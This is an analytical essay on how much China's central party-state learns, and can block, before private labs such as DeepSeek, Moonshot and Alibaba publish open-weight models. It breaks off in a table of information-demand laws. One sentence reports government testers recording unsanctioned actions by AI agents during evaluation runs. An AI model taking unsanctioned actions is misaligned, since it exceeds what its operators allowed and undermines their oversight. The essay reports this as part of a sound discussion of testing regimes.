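# What Beijing learns before a private Chinese AI lab releases a model

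## What would Beijing need to know before a release, and what counts as a review?

Several private Chinese companies build large AI models and publish them online for anyone to download for free. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are the best known abroad. The Communist Party and the government it directs (together, the party-state) have many ways to learn about a company's plans, through Party members on its staff, ministries that call managers in, public funds that own shares, and meetings with political leaders. It is much less clear whether the central organs of Party and government learn through these channels that a particular model is about to be released, and whether they could stop the release if they did. Below, "Beijing" means these central organs, not provinces and cities.

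### Why nobody can take back a published model

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given input. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines open weights as weights that are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone with enough computing power can adapt the model and run it outside the developer's app.

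The technical step of making a private model public takes hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model to that date. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which a ten-gigabit line can carry in under forty minutes. Real uploads run slower, and somebody has to write the documentation.

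Outsiders learn of a coming release through the companies' marketing habits. Moonshot launched K3 as an online service on 17 July 2026. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that the company planned to release the weights by 27 July, and it met that date. Anyone who read the news, including officials, had ten days' notice. Alibaba similarly previewed its Qwen3.8 model and promised to release the weights later. A lab could drop this habit and upload the weights before announcing them.

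A company that regrets a release can delete the model's page on Hugging Face, the American site from which developers around the world download models. That doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, and no central source records who has them. The licence may also let others put the files back up. Alibaba published Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable by its own terms and allows redistribution. Global Times' *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* gives Alibaba's figures from August: more than 3 billion cumulative downloads of Qwen models and over 300,000 derivative models built by other developers. Download counts overstate the number of holders, since one machine can fetch the same file many times, but a recall fails if even a few copies survive.

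One real limit on the spread is the cost of running the models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That reduces the number of people who could misuse one, but the well-funded groups that would worry a security official most can still afford the hardware.

### The labs and the state bodies

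Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. Six private companies matter most here.

- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, set off the current wave with its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It publishes the weights of its main models, including V4 in 2026.
- Alibaba's Qwen team belongs to the e-commerce and cloud group. Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face in September 2025. The team publishes models in many sizes but has kept some of its largest closed, Qwen3-Max in 2025 among them.
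- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models and usually publishes its flagship.
- Z.ai, also in Beijing and formerly known abroad as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models and usually publishes them too. GLM-5.2 won users in Silicon Valley because it came close to the leading American models at a much lower price.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, published the weights of its main language models in 2025.
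- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the exception. It has run its best Doubao models as a closed service and published smaller ones.

The 2025 pattern for Alibaba, MiniMax and ByteDance is only a guide to late 2026, because a firm makes this choice separately for each model. A ministry that knows a company's general policy still does not know what the company will do with its next model.

The labs are also somewhat further from the frontier than they were in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* put the best Chinese model in late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many benchmarks, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It estimated the lag at up to nine months. That gives officials less reason to hurry, since Chinese labs are mostly publishing abilities that American companies already sell, though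 American companies can refuse customers and a lab can't control who uses a model once it can be downloaded. The same article cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases because it lacks advanced chips, so a late model is weak evidence that the government held it up.

On the other side stand several separate bodies:

- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls and, since 16 October 2026, the export registration of listed technologies.
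- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planner, steers investment and large computing projects.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, receives the service filing that a public AI service needs before launch.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology runs national research programmes and research-ethics rules.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the software and telecoms industries.
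- Among the Party's own departments, the Organisation Department looks after party organisations and personnel, the Publicity Department supervises media and ideology, and the United Front Work Department handles relations with private business owners.

Information that reaches one of these bodies may not reach the others. "Beijing knew about the model" could therefore mean only that one official in one ministry knew, without having the responsibility or the means to act on it.

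### Five questions for any channel

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring that AI stays secure and controllable. Beijing's two aims are in tension, and Webster thinks the leadership has not yet struck a balance between them, which seems right. Official enthusiasm for open models therefore does not show how closely anyone checks them. Five questions can establish how close the checking is for any channel between a lab and the state.

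1. Does the state learn that a release is coming? General knowledge that a lab is training something large does not count. The information has to concern a particular model and the plan to publish it, which is what "advance notice" means here.
2. Does it learn in time? The notice has to arrive before the upload, with enough days left to act. The American scheme described below allows up to 30 days for government testing. The public gap in the case of Kimi K3 was ten.
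3. Does it learn what the model can do? A name and a date give very little. A company's own benchmark table gives more, and tests that officials run themselves give the most.
4. Is the firm obliged to tell? A voluntary channel works until a firm has a reason to keep quiet, and the releases that would worry a government most are the likeliest to supply one.
5. Can the recipient stop the release? The power may belong to the body that gets the information or to another body to which it reliably reports.

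A procedure counts as a pre-release review if the answer to all five questions is yes, meaning that the developer must submit the model, a body examines it, and that body can delay or refuse publication. For most channels, the answer is yes to one or two. The questions distinguish between knowing that a model is coming, examining it, and deciding whether it is released, and a state can do any one of these without the others.

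Accounts of China often conflate the power to stop a release with a review of the model. Webster writes that Beijing can certainly stop companies from releasing weights, by law or by other means, and concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials thought the risk tolerable. That power is hard to dispute, but the releases don't show that officials made such a judgment. They may have examined K3 and found it tolerable, or nobody with the power to stop it may have looked closely and no official formed a view. Governments can also review models they have no power to stop. American and British government testers analysed recent top Chinese models and rated their offensive cyber abilities as lagging significantly, but neither government had a say over whether Moonshot published anything.

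### British and American testing in 2026

The work of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in November 2023, is almost entirely examination. Developers give it models to test, often before launch. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30, always in voluntary collaboration with the companies, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its testers look at misuse, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* describes 122 test runs in late July 2026 in which the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute is not a regulator, and techUK (2024) explained that the institute meant its results as warning signs and did not intend to label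 systems "safe" or "unsafe".

Events in September 2026 showed that the institute cannot insist on testing a model before release. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the launch, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, and told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from the British until American authorities had tested them. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that Washington had dropped the request. The British government knew, like everyone else, that these models existed, but for some weeks it lost the chance to examine them and had no law it could use to require access. The Ada Lovelace Institute,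 a British research group, had already asked in July for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions on release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

If the developer cooperates, the British channel works well for learning that a model is coming, for timing, and especially for finding out what the model can do. But developers are not obliged to take part, and the government cannot use the channel to stop a release.

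The American arrangement rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the scheme authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline, that the definition may turn out to be narrow, and that the review period may be too short to find the risks. Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August and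 kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither officials nor companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted Astra.

Shortages of money and staff also limit testing. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, gets 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*. Even well-funded testing has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the particular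 settings of the test.

On paper, then, Washington can learn about a model and examine it, but cannot decide whether it is released. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them out of public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and said openly that it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from this sequence that the voluntary scheme is in effect a licensing regime. The think tank firmly opposes the president, and its view that OpenAI gave way because it had seen what happened to Anthropic is an inference, though a reasonable one. Just Security had argued that the courts would quickly block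 any permit system without a basis in statute. Both can be right, because the courts would not get to rule on a request that no company refuses.

A government may have the power to stop a model even if that power appears nowhere in the procedure that gives it information, so the fifth question has to cover Chinese practice as well as legal text. In the American episode, Anthropic could withdraw Fable because it had kept the weights, whereas Chinese open-weight labs publish theirs. If Beijing had ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3 on 28 July, Moonshot could have shut down its own service and deleted a web page, but other people's copies would have kept working.

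A bill before the US Congress comes closest to a yes on all five questions. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* sets out the terms of the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before first release, along with information on training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The bill has gone to committee, and no American developer has to submit anything under it yet.

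## What can a party organisation inside an AI company see and report?

The Communist Party has units inside companies, and foreign critics often see them as a way for Beijing to monitor the private sector. An AI lab with a few hundred employees almost certainly has party members on its staff, and some of them will know when the next model is due. Whether Beijing gets advance notice through the party unit depends on what the unit reports and to which office.

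### How a branch comes into being

Under Article 30 of the Party constitution, any workplace with three or more full party members should set up a party organisation. The Company Law requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities, and companies book the costs as a management expense. The first Company Law, in force from 1994, already provided for party organisations, long before Xi Jinping took power, though he has pushed them harder than his predecessors did.

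Neither text gives a branch the right to see business plans. The Party constitution lists tasks for units in private firms, which Ma (2024) quotes in *"Informal Regulation" of Private Internet Firms in China Through Party-Building*. The unit carries out Party policy, guides and supervises the firm's compliance with the law, unites the workers, protects their rights and promotes the firm's healthy development. Supervising compliance is the task most likely to matter here. A branch secretary who learned that managers were about to break an export rule would have a mandate to object, but a lawful release would give the secretary no such grounds.

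The three-member rule is also applied loosely. Some firms with enough members have no suitable candidate for secretary, and some employees never transfer their membership to their current workplace. According to Ma, the Party has seldom punished firms for such gaps, particularly when local party bodies don't notice them. A firm with fewer than three members is exempt in principle, but if it publishes content or matters to the economy, it will probably belong to a joint branch with other companies. One such branch, set up in Dezhou, Shandong province, in 2020, had six members from five internet firms.

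Party members who are not registered with their lab may be common, because AI labs hire many people straight from university. Xinhua's *中国共产党党内统计公报* (2026), the annual membership bulletin of the Party's Organisation Department, reports that the Party admitted 2.086 million people in 2025, 822,000 of them students. A young researcher who joined at university and never transferred their registration to the lab is still a party member, but does not count towards the three needed for a party organisation there.

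A party branch in a private firm answers to a local party body. Ma describes two kinds: committees for "two new organisations" (new types of business and social group) and party committees for the internet sector. These committees press firms to set up party units, but they cannot routinely organise activities inside the firms. The city and provincial party committees are above them. At the central level, Ma counts the Organisation Department and the CAC among the party institutions behind this work.

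In March 2023 the Party created a central Society Work Department, which took over coordinating party-building in private and mixed-ownership firms, industry associations and the gig economy. Its job is to organise people, which gives it no reason to follow AI models.

A party branch at DeepSeek would therefore report to a party body in Hangzhou, and one at MiniMax to a body in Shanghai. Moonshot and Z.ai have their offices in Beijing, but a branch at either company would also report first to a district or municipal committee, some levels below the central organs.

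### How many private firms have one

Enterprises had 1.692 million party organisations at the end of 2025, according to the latest official bulletin, carried by Xinhua. The bulletin does not separate private firms from state-owned ones. It says nearly every party organisation that should exist does, but it gives no coverage rate for enterprises, while the rate for townships and villages is above 99.9 percent.

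Xinhua's *China sees increasing number of private sector entities* (2025) put the number of private enterprises at over 58 million in May 2025. Even if each of the 1.692 million party units belonged to a different private firm, they would cover only about 3 percent of these enterprises. The share of private firms with their own unit must be lower, because many of the units are in state-owned firms and a large company can have dozens. NetEase, a Chinese games and internet company, for example, had a party committee and 22 branches in 2023.

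Older figures are far higher. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* (2020) used an official survey in which 48.3 percent of private firms had a party organisation in 2018, up from 35.6 percent in 2012. Another widely used figure is 73 percent for 2017. Neither figure can describe the whole private sector. MacroPolo counted 15.6 million private firms in 2018, and 48.3 percent of those would be 7.5 million, more than four times the number of enterprise party organisations in the latest bulletin. The survey of 3,973 firms probably over-represents larger and older companies, and joint branches may explain some of the remaining gap.

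The survey still helps show which kinds of firms have party units. MacroPolo found party organisations in 92.4 percent of the 500 largest private companies. Of the surveyed firms without one, 84 percent said they employed too few party members. Manufacturers were more than twice as likely to have a unit as wholesalers and retailers. A company such as Alibaba belongs with the largest companies. The start-up labs are harder to place because they have few employees, but their workforce is very educated and they get a lot of political attention.

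### What binds a state-owned firm and not a private one

In a state-owned company, Party rules require the party committee to discuss major decisions, senior appointments, large projects and the use of large sums of money before the board decides on them. The chairman of the board is normally also the party secretary. Since 2017, state-owned firms have had to write the Party's role into their charters. *From Party Policy to Law* (Zeng, 2026) describes the 2024 Company Law as the first time that company law formally gave the Party's grassroots branches a leading role and authority over major decisions.

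Suppose a state-owned telecoms operator trained a strong model and wanted to publish its weights. If the company's rules treated publication as a major decision, its Party committee would see the plan before the board did and could stop the release by sending the plan back. But the Party would not have examined the model itself unless the committee asked someone to test it.

The rule on major decisions does not apply to private firms, and they have no equivalent. Party members on the staff elect their secretary, whereas the Party's personnel system appoints the secretaries of large state-owned companies. The 2024 change covered companies that the state controls or wholly owns, and did not change the duty of private firms.

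In guidelines issued in 2012, the Organisation Department asked private firms to seek guidance from local party leaders on important managerial decisions, which could well include a model release. But the guidelines set no procedure or penalty, and the leaders they refer to are local rather than central.

The other is the party-building clause in a company's charter. About 5 percent of listed private firms had such a clause in 2018 and almost half had one by 2022, which looks like a rapid advance of Party control. The wording is less dramatic. CVTE, an electronics manufacturer in Guangzhou, added its clause in April 2022, and the text follows the Company Law closely: the company sets up party organisations and provides the necessary conditions for them. It gives the committee no vote and no right to information. A firm gains political goodwill from such a clause and gives up very little.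 (A special management share, which can carry a board seat or a veto, is a different and stronger instrument, and it works through ownership.)

### What the units do

CVTE and NetEase are examples of large private companies with active party committees. Researchers visited both in September 2023, along with two smaller firms in the same province.

CVTE had about 6,000 employees, of whom 1,700 were party members. Its party committee had seven members, most of whom also held a related management job. For instance, the personnel manager handled membership and the head of risk control handled discipline. The party secretary was the company's chief strategic resources officer. Neither the chief executive nor any board member sat on the committee. Its work centred on company culture, staff welfare and charity. The company also had what it called a "red supply chain" to carry information between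 party committees and branches. The examples given were joint events and study sessions.

At NetEase the party secretary was one of twelve vice-presidents, and the other committee members came from the central management group of 30 people. The company's head of public affairs insisted that the committee had no influence on commercial decisions. He had reason to say so, since NetEase trades in New York and tells American investors that no Communist Party official sits on its board. His account leaves out a patrol team that NetEase ran around the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022 to check news pages against the Party's line. The party committee guided the team, which made more than 200 suggestions about news and advertising.

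The two smaller firms had weaker party organisations. The chief executive of Lion TCR, a biotechnology company with headquarters in Singapore, said its party committee's function was symbolic, and no senior manager sat on it. At the Haoyuan Group, a family business that runs a tourist resort, the party secretary was the director of arts and decorations. The chairman's contacts with local officials mattered much more than the party unit.

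This evidence covers only four firms in one province, and managers speak carefully when they discuss the Party with foreign academics. But these limits don't easily explain the variation between firms. If the units had a standard reporting function, it would probably look more alike from firm to firm.

Larger samples show a similar pattern of influence. In 58.4 percent of listed private firms, at least one member of the party organisation also sits on the board, the supervisory board or the management team. Private firms with party units also tend to give more to charity and insure their employees better, though this may be because firms that can afford to do so are more likely to set up active units. Ma looked at the 100 leading internet firms in an official 2020 ranking and argues that local party bodies use the units to influence appointments and content moderation and to co-opt entrepreneurs.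 In return, the firms gain access to policymakers, but they lose interest when the unit brings more trouble than benefit. The Swedish National China Centre (2025) also reports that party organisations sometimes affect how a company is governed, and that their influence is less obvious in foreign-owned firms.

Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, argues that Chinese companies are "no longer private in any meaningful sense" and that the Party can use them at will for propaganda, surveillance or espionage. He emphasises the Party's disciplinary body, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, which can investigate and punish members for disloyalty as well as corruption. Johnson relies on Chinese documents available online, and concedes that nobody can independently verify their accuracy. His case for the Party's power over these firms is strong, and the 2020 crackdown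 on Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group is hard to interpret any other way. But his argument mostly concerns the Party's power to punish companies, not whether it receives a steady supply of information about their products.

NetEase's patrol team suggests how party work could extend to a lab's models. The Party cares a great deal about news, so NetEase's party committee had a substantive role in the company's output. If Beijing came to care as much about model weights, the party units in the labs could get a similar task fairly quickly. They would need people who can evaluate a model, which a committee of personnel and publicity managers does not have.

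### What the public record shows, lab by lab

Alibaba certainly has a party structure. It and Ant are Johnson's main case studies, and he describes their internal party organisations as complex. He says companies rarely mention such organisations in documents for investors, so a reader of Alibaba's annual report would learn little about who runs them or whether they have a say in products. A committee for the whole group would also be some distance from the Qwen team. If Alibaba arranges its branches by business area, as NetEase does, the nearest one would be in the cloud division.

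Johnson also treats ByteDance as a company with party organisations, but calls it organisationally opaque, even after years of hostile press coverage.

The case of DeepSeek has attracted more attention than evidence. In January 2025, days after the R1 release, Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster that the US government funds, published an investigation under the heading "Party links". Yam and Ha (2025), in *China's DeepSeek has close ties to Beijing*, offered two main pieces of evidence:

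- The authorities in Zhejiang province had listed High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, as a National High-tech Enterprise in December 2023. The status brings lower taxes and access to research subsidies.
- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had attended a symposium on 20 January 2025 at which Premier Li Qiang took comments on his annual work report.

Yam and Ha concluded from DeepSeek's tax status that its rise seemed to have government support "at the highest level". That is weak evidence, because hundreds of thousands of Chinese companies hold the same status. The founder's contact with the premier is a real political contact, but the report does not mention a party branch, committee or secretary at DeepSeek.

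DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of thirty main drafting units for a national plan on data security standards in 2023, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*. Officials who handled that plan presumably knew people at the company. Nye and Sun (2026) argue in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* that DeepSeek and Z.ai arrange their businesses to suit state priorities before anyone tells them to. They cite DeepSeek's funding, choice of licence and preference for Chinese chipmakers, and the models Z.ai trained entirely on Huawei chips. They do not name a party unit at either lab.

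These accounts do not document a party organisation at DeepSeek or Z.ai, or identify anyone who might head one. That is weak evidence that none exists, since companies have little reason to advertise a small branch and foreign investors may dislike reading about one.

Nye and Sun report that DeepSeek gave the chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon early access to its V4 model so that it would run well on their hardware. Engineers at two other companies therefore had access to V4 before the public did. An official who wanted early word of the release may have done better to ask them than to rely on any party branch.

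The three-member rule gives reason to expect party branches at Moonshot and MiniMax. About 4 percent of employees were party members at NetEase, and about 28 percent at CVTE. A lab with 200 people would have nine members at the first rate and 57 at the second, both well above the threshold. Finding a branch at Moonshot would therefore show only that the company follows a rule that applies to everyone. It would be more useful to know what other job the branch secretary holds and which meetings that job involves.

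### An engineer who knows the release date

Suppose an engineer at a Hangzhou lab is a party member and belongs to the lab's party branch. The engineer's team will upload a model's weights in nine days.

An engineer who belongs to the Party probably has no duty to report the release date. Party rules oblige ordinary members to report some things to their branch, such as how they carried out tasks the Party gave them, or evidence of misconduct by other members. The rules don't list an employer's product schedule, though they leave room for other matters that a member ought to report. The engineer's employment contract very likely forbids disclosure. The position changes if an official asks, because the National Intelligence Law requires every citizen, party member or not, to assist intelligence work. A party member who lied to the Party would also risk punishment under the disciplinary system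 that Johnson describes. But an official must already suspect that a release is coming to ask about it.

Party branches also have no form on which the release date would naturally appear. They hold regular meetings, typically a full one every quarter and smaller ones every month, to study documents, collect dues and admit new members, and their records cover those activities. The national bulletin, which gives a fair idea of what reaches the top, lists the number of members by age, sex, education and occupation, the number of applicants, and the awards for exemplary branches. With nine days to go, the next meeting might well fall after the upload.

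Suppose the engineer mentions the date anyway, and the branch secretary passes it on. It would first reach an official at the district or city internet-sector party committee, whose job is to set up party units and keep them active. That official has no responsibility for AI models and would have to decide, unprompted, to tell someone else about this one. The most likely recipient is the local cyberspace office, because the CAC is among the bodies behind party-building in internet firms. That office would then have to pass the news to the CAC's headquarters or to MOFCOM before any central body knew. In the case of Kimi K3, readers of the technology press knew the date ten days ahead.

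A senior party secretary is a better source than an engineer. If the lab's secretary is a vice-president, as at NetEase, they hear the release date in a management meeting and probably know several city officials personally. Mentioning the release to those officials would be natural, even prudent, for a company that wants a good relationship with the city. This seems the most plausible way for a party unit to give officials advance notice, but it depends on the secretary's willingness and leaves no public trace, so outsiders cannot tell how often it happens. The officials would learn the model's name, its release date and perhaps some benchmark scores. A secretary from the personnel department could not tell them whether the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities.

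If the officials disliked what they heard, the party branch could do little to help them, because it has no power over the release. They would have to call the founder, who might well listen, because private companies know what happened to Ant. But the officials' influence would come from their general power over the company, which they would have even if the lab had no party members.

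## What do ministries learn when they call labs to meetings?

Officials who want to know about a model can call the company in instead of waiting for a party branch to pass word up through a district committee. MOFCOM, the NDRC and the CAC are central bodies, so anything a manager tells them reaches Beijing directly. Outsiders can't easily find out what managers tell them, because neither side publishes minutes and most accounts come from unnamed people talking to reporters.

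### Four kinds of contact

The contacts differ in how formal they are and in what a company has to bring along.

- In a consultation, an agency that is drafting a rule asks companies, industry associations and researchers how it would affect them. The company brings arguments about costs and definitions.
- At an industry symposium, officials hear several companies on a broad theme. The NDRC has held such sessions with private firms regularly since 2023. Executives speak in front of their competitors, which makes it a poor place to reveal a release date.
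- An informal instruction, often called window guidance, tells companies what an agency wants without any published order. Information mostly flows towards the company.
- A summons for a talk (*yuetan*) is a formal act. The agency orders a company's responsible managers to appear, explain a problem and fix it, and it often announces the summons in public.

MOFCOM has consulted industry when revising the export catalogue, the list of technologies that China forbids or restricts for export. It revises the list with the Ministry of Science and Technology, and published a draft revision at the end of 2022 and the final version in December 2023. 段, 鲁 and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, found that MOFCOM had narrowed or clarified several of the draft's new entries on frontier technologies after hearing from industry. The final list had 134 entries, down from 164 in the 2020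 version. MOFCOM again consulted associations, businesses and the public before a smaller revision in July 2025, which added a restriction on making battery cathode materials, according to its spokesperson's published answers. Companies clearly benefit from being consulted, but a battery maker can argue about the wording of an entry without telling the ministry which factory it plans to build abroad, and an AI lab can argue about a definition without mentioning its next model.

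A summons is more specific, and an agency can use one to demand documents about a single product. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia, the American chipmaker, over its H20 chip. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator wanted Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks", meaning the possibility that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely. Nvidia also had to submit supporting documents, and the CAC cited China's laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025). A summons can also have serious consequences. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma and two executives of Ant Group, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share offering, giving the meeting as one of its reasons.

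### The meetings of June and July 2026

The best evidence that ministries and labs have discussed unreleased models is a July 2026 Reuters report, which The Straits Times published in full as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). According to the report, Chinese authorities had met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and other leading technology companies over the previous month to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. MOFCOM led the meetings and NDRC officials attended.

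All of this comes from three people whom Reuters did not name. Two said that participants discussed limits on both closed models and more open ones. Two said that the scope was still under discussion and that any restrictions might apply only to future models. Only one described the further ideas of making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law and restricting who can fund Chinese AI start-ups. Reuters could not establish how the limits would work, or whether and when they would take effect. Neither the ministries nor the companies answered its questions.

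The phrase about models yet to be released could mean that officials discussed each company's forthcoming models by name, which would give them advance notice. It could also mean that they discussed a rule covering all future models, which would not require names or release dates. The second reading fits the rest of the report better. The sources described a debate about scope and penalties, and they mentioned no particular model, release date, file or test. A rule about open weights also has to cover future models to have any effect, because published weights cannot be recalled.

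The list of companies is also odd if the aim was to learn about upcoming open-weight releases. Alibaba and ByteDance were keeping their top products closed at the time, so Z.ai was the only named participant that usually published its best model. The Reuters report does not mention Moonshot, which was about to launch K3, or place DeepSeek at the meetings. However, it says the companies "included" the three, so others may have attended.

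In Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, written the day after the report, Webster called the report suggestive but "not at all conclusive" and proposed two signs to watch for. Labs that used to publish their best models might start keeping them closed, or open models might begin to carry government-required limits. He had reason to be careful. When Alibaba first kept its best model closed, earlier in 2026, he and others wondered whether officials were behind it. Open releases from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai then suggested that Alibaba had made a business decision.

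Worries about American models and about Chinese technology leaving the country seem to have driven the meetings. Two of the sources said officials feared that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities, against Chinese interests. In April the NDRC had ordered Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, and the authorities were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control law. Officials with these concerns would ask a lab who can access its technology from abroad, but they might never ask what its next model can do.

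The same report describes a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, which a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. They proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Basic tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced technology would face a security review, and developers could not release the most sensitive frontier models to the public, or could offer them only inside China. The middle tier comes close to a pre-release review. No ministry had adopted the scheme, but the experts would hardly have proposed security reviews for advanced open models if they thought such reviews were already taking place.

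### What MOFCOM said in October

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM published a draft list of AI, biomedical and solar technologies whose export it proposed to forbid or restrict, and introduced the temporary export registration the same day. In answers to the press reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), its spokesperson said that MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology, with the authorities for each industry, had arranged for research institutes and industry bodies to assess the proposals. The spokesperson said they had also "fully" heard the views of the main companies.

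Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, said the revision had been under way since the first half of the year, with departments taking in feedback from research institutions and industry (The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, 2026).

These statements make the Reuters account more credible because they confirm that officials were consulting companies about AI exports at around the right time. But neither the ministry nor Yuyuan Tantian named the companies consulted or mentioned unreleased models, so the statements don't confirm the part of the account most relevant here. Both also had an interest in presenting the rules as the result of careful consultation, because the draft had alarmed foreign users of Chinese models.

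The first purpose the spokesperson gave for the registration was to understand the demand for exporting the listed technologies. By then MOFCOM had been talking to the main companies for months, yet it still wanted a register to find out who planned to export what. Perhaps the meetings had covered only the largest firms, or had left the ministry with impressions when it wanted records. Either way, MOFCOM was evidently not content to rely on what it had learned through consultation.

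### What officials asked about chips

Chinese agencies have questioned AI companies about their plans in some detail when the subject was hardware. The record starts in the summer of 2025, around the time of the Nvidia summons, when the CAC and other agencies summoned Tencent and ByteDance over their purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips and met Baidu and several smaller firms. According to *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, officials asked why the companies needed Nvidia chips when they could buy from Chinese suppliers. They also worried that the materials Nvidia had asked its customers to submit for review by the American government might contain sensitive information.

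In September, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). Several companies had indicated that they would order tens of thousands and had begun testing with server suppliers. The regulator stepped in before the purchases were complete, and a review of models would need similar timing.

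In 2026 the contacts became more like an application procedure. NDTV Profit's *China Tells Alibaba, Tech Firms To Ready Nvidia H200 Orders* reported that in January regulators let Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance start discussing how many of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips they would require. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they were interested in more than 200,000. By July officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some if each stated how many it needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) added that the total for all buyers combined might stay below 200,000. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that the first chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August under import licences that officials granted case by case.

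Apart from the Nvidia summons, which the CAC announced itself, most of this again comes from unnamed sources. But over a year, several news organisations reported separate episodes in which officials consistently wanted numbers and reasons and used the answers to make decisions.

An official could use a company's chip request to estimate the largest model it could train on those chips. An H200 performs about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Ten thousand of them, running for three months at a third of their peak speed, would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 calculations, roughly eight times as many as DeepSeek's V3 model needed in 2024. The estimate would be loose, because the company may own other chips, rent computing power abroad or use the new ones to serve customers. The official also wouldn't know when training would end, whether the company would publish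 the weights, or whether the model could write malicious code.

The companies answered these questions because they wanted the chips. An official who controls a scarce import can require a detailed answer before approving it, and a company that answers unconvincingly loses its allocation. Officials have no such leverage over the publication of weights, because a lab needs nothing scarce from a ministry to upload a file.

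### What an agency may demand

Chinese law gives the state wide powers to demand information, so a company that withholds information in a meeting can be ordered to hand it over. The table lists the main powers. Foreign critics usually cite the first three laws.

| Law | Who can ask | On what occasion | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | State security bodies, police intelligence and military intelligence | Intelligence work | Support and cooperate; officers with approval may question staff and read or take files |
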